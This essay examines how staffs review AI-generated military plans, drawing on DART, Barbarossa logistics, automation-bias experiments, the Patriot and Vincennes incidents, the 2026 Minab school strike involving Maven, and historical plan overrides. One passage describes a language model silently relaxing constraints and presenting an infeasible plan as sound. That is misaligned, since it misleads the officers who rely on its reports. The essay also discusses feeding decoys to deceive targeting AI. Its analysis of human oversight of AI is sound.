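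*Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) describes how a planner used DART to test a deployment. The planner loaded a deployment list, viewed it on a map, edited the entries and set the number and capacity of the aircraft, ships and ports. The planner then ran a simulation of the move. Graphs showed when the forces would arrive and how each port's workload compared with its capacity, and the planner could fix a problem and run the simulation again. DART made each round of logistics feedback faster, but it did not determine how large an army to send or what the army should do there.

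DART's builders made two claims about speed. Berliner and colleagues write that the time between running a simulation and acting on the result had often been days and was now minutes. BBN credits DART with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. These claims can both be true if a single run took minutes but the whole analysis still took a day, in which case people and data accounted for most of the remaining time. Berliner and colleagues come close to saying this when they name the planner's skill with the tools as the new limit and predict that easier access to the data may create a need to make it more accurate. Neither document describes a timed comparison.

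The best-known claim about DART is that its use in the Gulf repaid everything the US government had spent on AI research in 30 years. A narrower version counts only DARPA's spending. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, attributes the broader claim to a Department of Commerce study but shows no calculation. The study, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, drew on a questionnaire and expert advice. Checking the claim would require knowing how many days of work DART saved, what each day was worth and what the research had cost.

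Stucker and Kameny, who did not build DART, attribute the speed of the deployment mainly to the intelligence and "can-do attitude" of the people involved, together with modern planning procedures and computerised information. They recommend using rough totals for the first estimates and detailed data for the actual moves. The safest conclusion is that DART helped planners repeat the planning cycle more often during a chaotic autumn. This is good evidence that a planning tool can be useful in a crisis, but it does not reliably show how much DART saved.

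### German supply and the invasion of 1941

The Germans who planned the invasion of the Soviet Union knew roughly how far their supplies would stretch, and chose objectives well beyond that. This was a bigger difficulty for them than speed. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes a plan in which motorised units would advance quickly for 300 miles (about 480 km), then pause while railway troops rebuilt the lines and others set up depots. *Rejecting Catastrophe*, a study of the German high command, puts the objectives 1,000 to 1,500 km from the start, which is two to three times the length of the first advance.

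The planners dealt with the gap by assuming that they would defeat most of the Red Army near the frontier, before the pause. But *Rejecting Catastrophe* finds that they overestimated the number of Soviet units in the western districts by 30 to 50%. A reviewer who checked only the tonnage for the first 480 km might have passed the plan and missed the assumption that would make it fail, which was that the war would be nearly over by the time of the pause.

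Senior commanders regularly received supply figures during the campaign. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* takes them from the diary of Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's general staff. In late July, only 30 or 40 trains a day were arriving for all the fronts combined. On 7 August Halder noted that the number should rise to 58, but it did not reach that level until September. He also thought that heavy trucks could cover the remaining 400 km from the railheads to Moscow, Leningrad and Poltava.

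The trucks wore out. By 11 September the army had lost 22% of its cars and trucks. On 18 November Halder put the loss at 30%, with another 55% in need of repair. That left either 15% or about 32% of the vehicles sound, depending on whether the 55% refers to the original fleet or to what remained of it. *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, a book passage copied to a history forum, assumes that one third of the central army group's trucks were out of action at any time. That was reasonable for the summer but far too low for November. The same deduction would leave the brigade with 67% of its tankers, below the 71% that the coast road needs.

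The same passage contains a good example of a logistics estimate that gave commanders a choice they could weigh. In mid-July the army's quartermaster general estimated that he could supply an attack on Moscow by 17 divisions if the rest of the army group stayed roughly where it was. Nobody knows whether he was right, because Hitler sent much of the armour north and south in August instead. The passage is also weak evidence, because it comes from a forum copy of a book.

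By 19 November, the advance on Moscow was failing, and Hitler wanted to leave the next year's objectives to be "determined by the performance of our railroads". Supply problems, the winter and a Red Army much larger than the Germans had expected all contributed to the failure. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* challenges the usual view among historians that the Soviet network was ramshackle, a view that German railway officials did much to create. If the lines were better than those officials claimed, more of the blame for the supply problems falls on how the Germans ran them.

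### Routing and ammunition in 2026

Transportation Command still buys some of its feasibility software from BBN, now part of the defence company RTX, which advertises that it can analyse large numbers of plans "within minutes or hours". The newer AI tools seem to help most with predicting conditions along a route. General Reed, the head of the command, told DefenseScoop in June that AI helps his staff predict, from the weather and sea conditions, when they can speed up the flow through an area and when they will have to slow or reroute it. A ship delayed two days by a storm can disrupt a deployment list as much as a missing ship, so better forecasts would be valuable.

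A faster loop would have to account for supply, including artillery ammunition. The Army's Maven system has made it much quicker to find targets and assign them to guns, so the guns can run out of shells sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to cover resupply. Nobody has built this extension, although parts of it are in development.

| Step | How the Army does it now | What the software would do |
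|---|---|---|
| Forecast the need | Staff estimate it from planned targets, the enemy and the pace of fighting | Use the targets that Maven already holds |
| Find out what the units have | Units report their stocks and their needs for the next one to three days | Show stocks in near-real time |
| Write the order | Staff check the reports and ask what each depot has | Keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve |
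| Plan the deliveries | Staff arrange trucks and routes with everyone involved, including commanders whose ground the trucks will cross | Produce a delivery plan in minutes from a live map of routes and threats |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that parcel companies solve this kind of delivery problem every day, so the algorithms exist. They acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire. A more basic difference is that parcel companies know where their trucks and packages are. Separate units and depots hold the Army's information, often in their own spreadsheets, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider getting access to it harder than writing the software.

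They also warn that officers may stop cross-checking if they believe the system has already done it. A supply officer who now phones a battery about its stock may learn by chance that the road is flooded. With a shared screen, the officer would not need to phone, and would miss the news about the road unless somebody had entered it.

### How the figures go wrong

The Army's unit supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Even a correct report goes out of date quickly. If a battery reports 1,000 shells at 06:00 and fires 60 an hour, it has 520 left at 14:00. A tool that still uses the morning figure will send the next truck to another unit. The reviewer can roughly correct the figure by subtracting the battery's expected use since the report. If the stock could still be anywhere between 200 and 800 shells, the reviewer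 should call the battery.

**Consumption rates from another setting.** In the winter of 1941–42, analysts in Washington tried to estimate how well the German army in the Soviet Union was supplied. They had very little information, so they took US Army figures for the number of rounds a gun fires in a day of combat and adapted them to German weapons. The CIA compared these estimates with Halder's diary. For part of August, the analysts had estimated about 66,000 tons of ammunition a day, but the Germans had used about 8,200. Their fuel estimate for late September was too low, at about 6,500 tons a day when the army needed 11,100.

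The analysts nevertheless reached roughly the right conclusion, that the Germans had enough supplies overall but ran short at certain times and places. They had also overestimated the trains by a factor of four or five, and the two mistakes largely cancelled out. Anyone who looked only at the final balance would have missed both. A reviewer should therefore compare at least one input with a measured figure, even when the total looks sensible.

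Fuel rates from peacetime exercises can also be too low, because in war vehicles idle in queues, take detours and drive across fields. If the brigade's rate were too low by the same proportion as the Washington estimate, each vehicle would burn about 2.55 litres per kilometre. Travel on the coast road alone would then require 918,000 litres, far more than the tankers can deliver in a day even in the good case.

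**A limit that the tool relaxes without saying so.** When no plan satisfies every limit, a strict planning program reports that there is no solution. That is awkward for a user who needs an answer, so designers often let the program exceed a limit at a price:

choose x and s to minimise f(x) + w × s, subject to g(x) ≤ b + s and s ≥ 0

As in the earlier formula for transport aircraft, f(x) is the time in hours, g(x) the fuel used and b the fuel available. The new term s is the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit, and w is the penalty for each litre over it.

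In the bad case on the inland road, a plan that waits for fuel takes about 65 hours. A plan that ignores the shortage takes 16 hours but is 393,000 litres short on the first day. If the designer has set the penalty at one hour for every 20,000 missing litres, the reckless plan scores about 36 and the sound one scores 65, so the program recommends the reckless plan because its score is lower. It would recommend the sound plan only if the penalty were at least about one hour for every 8,000 missing litres. The colonel probably doesn't know that this setting exists.

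A language model can do something similar in words, but with no penalty setting for anyone to inspect. It might write that the column "refuels en route" without assigning any tankers, or produce a plan that depends on tankers that division has not promised.

The staff should ask for a list of every limit the plan exceeds, and by how much. With an optimisation program, this means printing every variable s (the amount over a limit) that isn't zero. With a language model, an officer has to compare the plan's demands with the real stocks. The staff could also rerun the tool with half the tankers. If the timetable stays the same, someone should work out by hand whether the tankers can supply the plan before the colonel signs it.

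## Why reviewers accept wrong advice, and how to organise the review

An officer can have enough time, a good list of questions and correct fuel figures, and still approve a bad plan because the software recommended it. This is automation bias. It can cause an error of commission, such as sending tanks over a bridge that the tool wrongly rates as strong enough, or an error of omission, such as never asking about the border because no warning appeared on the screen.

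Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting correct advice. It attracts less attention, partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). But a brigade that rejects a sound plan loses time, and the replacement may be worse.

Trying to stop a staff from accepting bad plans can easily make it reject more good ones, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, 90 of them good, and the staff accepts 20% of the bad plans and rejects 5% of the good ones. It then accepts two bad plans and rejects four or five good ones. The commander warns everyone never to trust the machine, and the staff now accepts 10% of the bad plans and rejects 15% of the good ones. It accepts one bad plan and rejects 13 or 14 good ones, so the warning has stopped one bad plan and caused nine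 more needless rejections. That may be worth it if a bad plan gets people killed and a needless rejection takes 20 minutes to put right, but a commander who counts only the bad plans won't notice the extra rejections.

### Two air-defence disasters

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, so the battery's crew had little other information, but British investigators also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

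The usual example of the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry describes more mixed evidence. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while officers reported that it was diving towards the ship. But an operator had also picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and this misleading signal helped convince the crew to disregard the Aegis data.

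### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave a simple identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant looked at an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wingtips and the tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft were hidden. They gave a first answer and then read a recommendation that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst. They were also told that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers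 decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood.

The results for wrong and right advice come from the five easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer by looking at the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
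| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, from the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, from the main results | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The top two rows measure the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which a cadet received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so cadets had no wrong advice to follow in them. The 8.3% covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, so it's the better guide to how often a reviewer accepts a bad recommendation.

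Even 8.3% understates how often wrong advice sways someone who starts out right, because participants who had already made the same mistake had nothing to change. In practice rounds the cadets scored 77% and the public 52%, barely better than chance, and people who can hardly do a task themselves have little reason to resist advice about it. If each group's first answers in the real rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned a correct answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the public.

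The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But only about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds can have contained right advice, so the reported 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine-tenths of it. More probably, the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

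The bottom two rows should agree, but they don't, and the paper doesn't explain why. Each lower rate is about half the corresponding higher one, so the lower pair may leave out some type of answer change. In both pairs the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups still holds.

Cadets also paid attention to the adviser's stated reliability. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. In the experiment, the reliability label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless see the cadets' response to it as a sign of well-judged trust, as it would be in ordinary life.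 The cadets gave more weight than the public did to a claim about testing that they could not check, and an officer reading a vendor's brochure is in the same position.

It's unclear what made the cadets more resistant. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but in their regression they found no significant effect of knowledge of AI, trust in AI or practice scores once they controlled for group. The groups also differed in nationality and were tested three years apart. The cadets' training may have helped, but an army couldn't tell from this evidence what to copy.

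### Experts under a countdown

Senior staff officers know their work better than cadets do, so a test of experienced professionals is a useful comparison. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

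The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, the AI's advice led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. The average error still fell with AI help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A headquarters that judges a planning tool by its average performance could likewise miss that the tool's advice causes more wrong decisions than it corrects.

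Some of the 38 experts' changes might have happened without AI, because people who estimate something twice often give different answers. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

These overturned judgments were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases on each side are too few to be sure of that difference, and Rosbach and colleagues report it without a statistical test. They have firmer evidence that experts relied more on the system when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's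 confidence is poor evidence of a good review.

### From single judgments to whole plans

Both experiments tested small visual judgments with a known answer. A plan contains hundreds of claims, several people read it over minutes or hours, and some of its faults become clear only when the enemy reacts. A rate of 7% or 8% therefore can't be applied to plans. No published trial seems to have given staffs machine-made plans with known faults and compared how many of the faults the staffs caught under different kinds of review.

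Results may well be worse with plans. The cadets could see the answer in the picture, while a reviewer often has to phone somebody to find out whether a bridge is open. Participants in both experiments had also formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a finished plan has not. On the other hand, a staff has more time and several specialists, one of whom may already know whether the bridge is open.

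A more accurate tool can also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool gets 10% of its plans wrong and its wary reviewers miss a fifth of the bad ones. Then 2% of all the plans they review are bad and get approved. If an improved tool gets only 3% wrong, but its reviewers relax and miss 70% of the bad plans, that share is 2.1%, so the improvement has made the process faster but no safer.

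### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. AI tools helped gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess damage, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in March, but both governments declined to explain exactly how they used the tools. Some officers involved in military AI warned in the report that people could come to rely too much on its output.

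On the first day, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), citing the news outlet Drop Site News, puts the dead at 156 or more, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, without evidence. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not published the investigation it began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

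The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials on condition of anonymity. According to NDTV's summary, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the school stood on former military land, and the main US database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and play markings. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also notes that the record wasn't updated after the site changed. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with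 the earlier images, so part of the story is still missing.

In this account, the mistake in the record came before AI was involved. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that officials told Bloomberg the site was entered into the Maven system with other possible targets and was among those recommended for the first day. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials say that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If they are right, this was an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

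Other failures would have mattered even without AI. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from the team checked the site, according to Focus' *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's findings.

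So officials have alleged that AI played a part, but this has not been publicly established. Nobody outside the inquiry knows what Maven displayed about the school, who approved the target or how long that person looked at it. A staff working from paper might have made the same mistake with the same database. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV that he believes a human made the decision with help from AI. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too much on the AI, since accepting a recommendation without checking it is also a decision. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that legal finding doesn't establish what the software did.

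### Judging before seeing the plan

Before anyone opens a machine-made plan, the officers who will review it should write down a rough answer of their own, as well as the plan's purpose. A few estimates will do, since writing a full rival plan would use up the time the tool saves. At 12:45, before the brigade's planning tool produces its first draft, the logistics officer could note how much fuel the march should need, the operations officer the likely route and arrival time, and the intelligence officer where an enemy would most probably attack. Two minutes is enough, as long as they write separately so that they don't all adopt the most senior officer's guess.

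At 12:50 they compare their notes with the plan. If the logistics officer expected about 600,000 litres and the plan provides 200,000, somebody has to find out why. The pathologists in the experiment tended to settle about halfway between their own figure and the machine's. That is a reasonable way to estimate a percentage, but a colonel choosing between two roads can't average them, so someone has to go back to the source when the notes and the plan disagree.

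There is only weak direct evidence that this habit helps. Everyone in both experiments judged first, so neither had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away. One anecdote in its favour is the War College team that asked its AI system first and then built on a flawed plan. The habit could make officers averse to the advice, because those who have written down a number may defend it. The colonel can make this less likely by asking what would explain the difference between the officer's number and the system's before asking which is right.

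### A dissenter and a separate checker

In each review, one officer should be assigned to argue that the plan will fail. Petraeus told NDTV that leaders need "the doubters and the critics" as much as the true believers. He was speaking from experience, and no measured result for plan reviews supports his view. Still, when students and their AI system both overlooked Taiwan in the Army strategists' exercise, an instructor outside the team noticed the omission.

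Colleagues know the dissenter has orders to object, so they may stop listening. The dissenter should therefore bring one specific way in which the plan fails, with the evidence for it, and speak before the colonel has shown a preference. "The column reaches the junction with no tanker within 100 km" is much harder to dismiss than a general unease about supply. The job should rotate among officers who know enough to raise the right objections, because if the same major does it every day, the rest of the staff will soon attribute the objections to that major's personality.

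The person who checks the plan should also be someone other than the person who ran the tool. Whoever wrote the prompt chose the documents and the limits, and is likely to find the result sensible for the same reasons they made those choices. The evidence for this is better, though it comes from outside planning. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best countermeasures to misplaced trust make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

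A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers rely on the same data. Suppose each misses 30% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of the flaws. If they use the same wrong map, both will miss every flaw in that map. A second officer who had looked up the Minab site in the main database would have found the same wrong label. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. These may well help, provided they can access information that the original entry lacked, such as the analysts' remarks of 2019.

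An independent source is also the best defence against deception. War on the Rocks points out that an enemy can exploit officers' deference to a machine by feeding the machine decoy formations and false signals, without touching its software. The brigade's checker should therefore have a telephone and a scout's report or recent photograph to compare with the plan.

### Planted errors and written reasons

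A headquarters can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the plans they review during exercises. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with X-ray software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. If an exercise controller hides 20 errors in a set of machine-made orders and the staff finds 14, the catch rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%.

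The same exercise gives a rough idea of how many real errors remain. If the staff also found seven errors that nobody had planted, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the total number of real errors is about

7 × 20 ÷ 14 = 10

so three are still in the orders. Planted errors are usually easier to find, which makes three an optimistic figure. The controller should include things that are missing, such as a refuelling stop, because language models leave out required points far more often than they invent facts. Some of the plans should be entirely sound, since otherwise a staff could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The controller must also keep these plans out of live systems and remove every planted error afterwards.

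No trial appears to have tested whether a named dissenter improves the review of military plans. A staff could soon gather this evidence by reviewing half its plans with a named dissenter and half without. It could also measure how many flaws it finds per minute, which the brigade had to guess when it decided how long to spend on review.

The brigade's form already has fields for who confirmed each fatal assumption and when. Reviewers should give the same kind of reason for every decision, including acceptances. After a month, the headquarters can then count the bad plans it accepted and the good plans it refused.

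The Minab case shows how a written record can fail. According to Bloomberg, the analysts who noticed the school in 2019 recorded what they saw, but the note sat for seven years in a system that the targeting database couldn't read. A doubt has to stay with the plan, so the brigade should write it at the top of the order the colonel signs, where the next person to handle the plan can't miss it.

### How many plans one officer can review

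Admiral Pierre Vandier, who oversees digital transformation for NATO, told the Wall Street Journal that the number of targets people can nominate with AI is "just skyrocketing". The number of people who can examine those targets is not growing at that pace. Suppose each of 1,000 targets needs half an hour of attention from someone whose job is to protect civilians. That comes to 500 hours of work, which would take a team of ten five 10-hour days and one person 50. The half-hour is invented, but a single officer could not do this job before a surprise attack under any plausible estimate.

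A commander should therefore work out the limit before turning the tool on:

number of plans = reviewers' minutes available ÷ minutes needed for each plan

With one qualified reviewer and 30 minutes, the brigade can examine one plan thoroughly or three for ten minutes each. If the tool offers 40, at least 37 go unread. It's better to ask for three plans that rest on different assumptions than to skim 40. The limit might exclude a brilliant plan, but a plan that nobody has time to check isn't much use to a colonel who has to answer for it.

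When more plans arrive than the limit allows, the headquarters has to add reviewers, extend the deadline or leave some plans unapproved. Telling the same officer to read faster would push that officer towards the hurried reliance that Rosbach and colleagues measured, even though it is the one response that always seems to have no drawback.

### Whether a fast review is only a formality

Many critics think this review is only a formality after the machine has already made the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. War on the Rocks similarly cites research by Kahn and two colleagues on how little protection a human in the loop provides when the interface encourages the user to agree.

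An officer who has only ten seconds to review a whole plan is just adding a signature. The rate assumed for the brigade is a 5% chance, per minute of reading, of finding any given fatal flaw that reading can find. At that rate, ten seconds of reading would find fewer than 1% of those flaws, and ten minutes would find about 40%.

But a quick review can still catch errors. The cadets had only seconds to study each aircraft, yet they resisted wrong advice more than nine times out of ten because they knew the task and had the evidence in front of them. In Minab, checking a recent photograph might have saved the school, whereas an hour spent on the database entry would probably have changed nothing. A short review can work if the reviewer has a source of information that the tool didn't supply, knows what to look for and can stop the plan without having to persuade anyone first. A headquarters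 can test its reviews by planting errors in the plans, and if reviewers catch hardly any, the critics are right that reviews there are empty.

It should then stop describing the signature as human judgment and move the judgment to a point where people have time for it. Petraeus favours machines that act on very specific criteria set by people. A commander could decide in advance that the software may reroute convoys on friendly roads by itself, but that crossing a border or firing a weapon always requires approval from an officer with an independent source. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures can cause harm, even when no individual soldier is biased, if they make soldiers rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The commander's rules therefore need the same review as a plan, with a dissenter, a separate checker and somebody's written reasons, and there is time for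 this because the rules are not written under a two-hour deadline.

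## When leaders tried to stop a plan: Germany 1914, Kyoto 1945, Cuba 1962

Finding a fault in a plan helps only if someone with authority then stops or changes the plan. This decision, called an override, is hard because the planners usually know much more about carrying out the plan than the leader who has to approve it.

The leaders who questioned the plans of 1914, 1945 and 1962 had much the same problem as a colonel reviewing a machine-generated plan, although no software was involved. Each was given a finished plan that he could not have written himself, and had to work out which questions would expose its weaknesses.

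| Question | Germany, 1914 | Kyoto, 1945 | Cuba, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the planners propose? | An attack on France first, then Russia | Kyoto as a first-choice target for the atomic bomb | A surprise air strike, probably followed by an invasion |
| What did the leader know that they didn't? | That Britain had offered to keep France neutral, which turned out to be false | The city itself, and the politics of occupying Japan | Little that was secret, but he cared more about Berlin and the allies |
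| How much time was there? | A few hours | About eight weeks | Six days before he had to speak in public |
| Did another plan exist? | No, the planners had dropped it in 1913 | Yes, other cities were on the list | Yes, a blockade |
| What followed? | A war on two fronts | Nagasaki took Kyoto's place | The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles |

### The Kaiser asks for a different war

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its plan sent seven of its eight armies west to defeat France quickly and left one to hold off the Russians until the others could come back by train.

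On 1 August 1914 Berlin received a telegram from Prince Lichnowsky, its ambassador in London, who had been talking to the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. The blog Chicago Boyz (2018) explains that Lichnowsky thought Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany attacked only Russia. Grey had made no such offer. According to HistoryNet, the Germans had misinterpreted some vague remarks.

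Kaiser Wilhelm II was delighted. He recalled Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, who was already carrying the signed mobilisation order, and told him to march the whole army east. Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said that the army would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies, and that the existing arrangements had taken a year to complete and could not be altered. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

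The uncle, who had the same name, had led the Prussian army against France in 1870. In old age he rejected the assumption behind the 1914 plan. According to a book on the Marne campaign reproduced on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), he concluded that Germany could not hope to defeat one enemy with a quick offensive in the west and then turn on the other. He told parliament in 1890 that a future war might last seven years or even thirty.

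The younger Moltke's answer was probably true when he gave it, but partly because of his own earlier decision. The General Staff used to keep a second plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, for sending the main force against Russia. According to the encyclopedia article *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-Online, 2021), Moltke cancelled it in 1913, which in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without attacking France first. Few German officers expected France to stay out of such a war, and keeping two sets of timetables up to date took a lot of work. Still, a leader who hears that something can't be done should ask whether the obstacle is physical or the result of a decision not to prepare.

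The Kaiser didn't give way at once. He wired King George V that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding the mobilisation, but that he would leave France alone if British forces guaranteed its neutrality. Meanwhile, the foreign minister asked the German ambassador in Paris to keep France quiet, according to Weapons and Warfare. *Wrong Information*, a short entry on the timeline site Historydraft, says the Kaiser also held back the march into Luxembourg until the king replied. The reply made the misunderstanding clear, and the Kaiser told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want."

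So the override would have been based on a mistake. If Moltke had obeyed and sent the army east, France could have attacked a nearly undefended frontier. But the Kaiser handled the pause well by stopping the one step he couldn't reverse while he checked whether the offer was real.

### Whether the railways could have done it

General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway department, answered Moltke in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on two fronts") (Staabs, 1925). He used 85 pages of text, tables and maps to argue that the railways could have redirected the deployment. According to HistoryNet, he claimed they could have moved a million men, in four armies, east in ten days.

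Moltke and Staabs may both have been right, because they answered different questions. The Kaiser had asked to send the whole army east, and Moltke said that it couldn't go. Staabs wrote about sending four armies east, which would have left three in the west to face the French. Nobody seems to have asked that day how much of the army could go east, and by when. A planner can answer that question with a number, which is much more useful to a leader than a refusal.

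Staabs is not a neutral witness, though. He wrote with eleven years' hindsight, and Chicago Boyz describes him as angry at what he saw as a slur on the railway staff. He also published when it was common to blame Moltke, who had died in 1916. Zuber, a historian of German war planning, describes semi-official histories written by retired officers from 1920 onwards. They claimed that Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had left him a nearly infallible plan and that Moltke had not understood it. That story protected the reputation of everyone else on the staff. No train ever ran on Staabs's timetable, and even a perfect timetable would not have shown whether a million men could fight where they got off, far from their depots.

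Historians have also changed their minds about how much the timetables mattered. In the 1950s Gerhard Ritter used the General Staff's decisions to argue that German soldiers and statesmen had worked fatefully against each other. 1914-1918-Online disputes this, and the book on the Marne rejects the idea of a "military doomsday machine" that dragged the leaders into war. The politicians had some warning from Moltke, who sent the chancellor a memorandum on 29 July, three days before the Kaiser's request. The memorandum, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images, explained how each country's mobilisation would bring on the next. Austria had mobilised eight army corps against Serbia, Moltke wrote, and Russia was preparing twelve. 29 July was already late for the chancellor to ask for a plan for fighting Russia alone, but it was better than the evening of 1 August.

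### Stimson takes Kyoto off the list

In the spring of 1945, a committee of Army Air Forces officers and scientists looked for Japanese cities to attack with the first atomic bombs. It worked for General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the program building the bombs. *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) lists the requirements the committee discussed on 10 and 11 May. A target had to be important and lie in an urban area more than three miles across. It also had to be something a blast could damage effectively, and it had to be likely to escape other attacks until August.

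Kyoto was first on a list of five targets for the atomic bomb. It was an industrial city of a million people, and factories had moved there because it had not been bombed. The scientists also liked its universities, according to The Daily Star's *The man who saved Kyoto from the atomic bomb*. The committee thought the inhabitants "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. Under a directive of 15 May, the Army Air Forces were to leave Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata alone so that each would be intact when the bomb was ready, according to the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. Being on the target list therefore protected Kyoto from firebombing for a few weeks.

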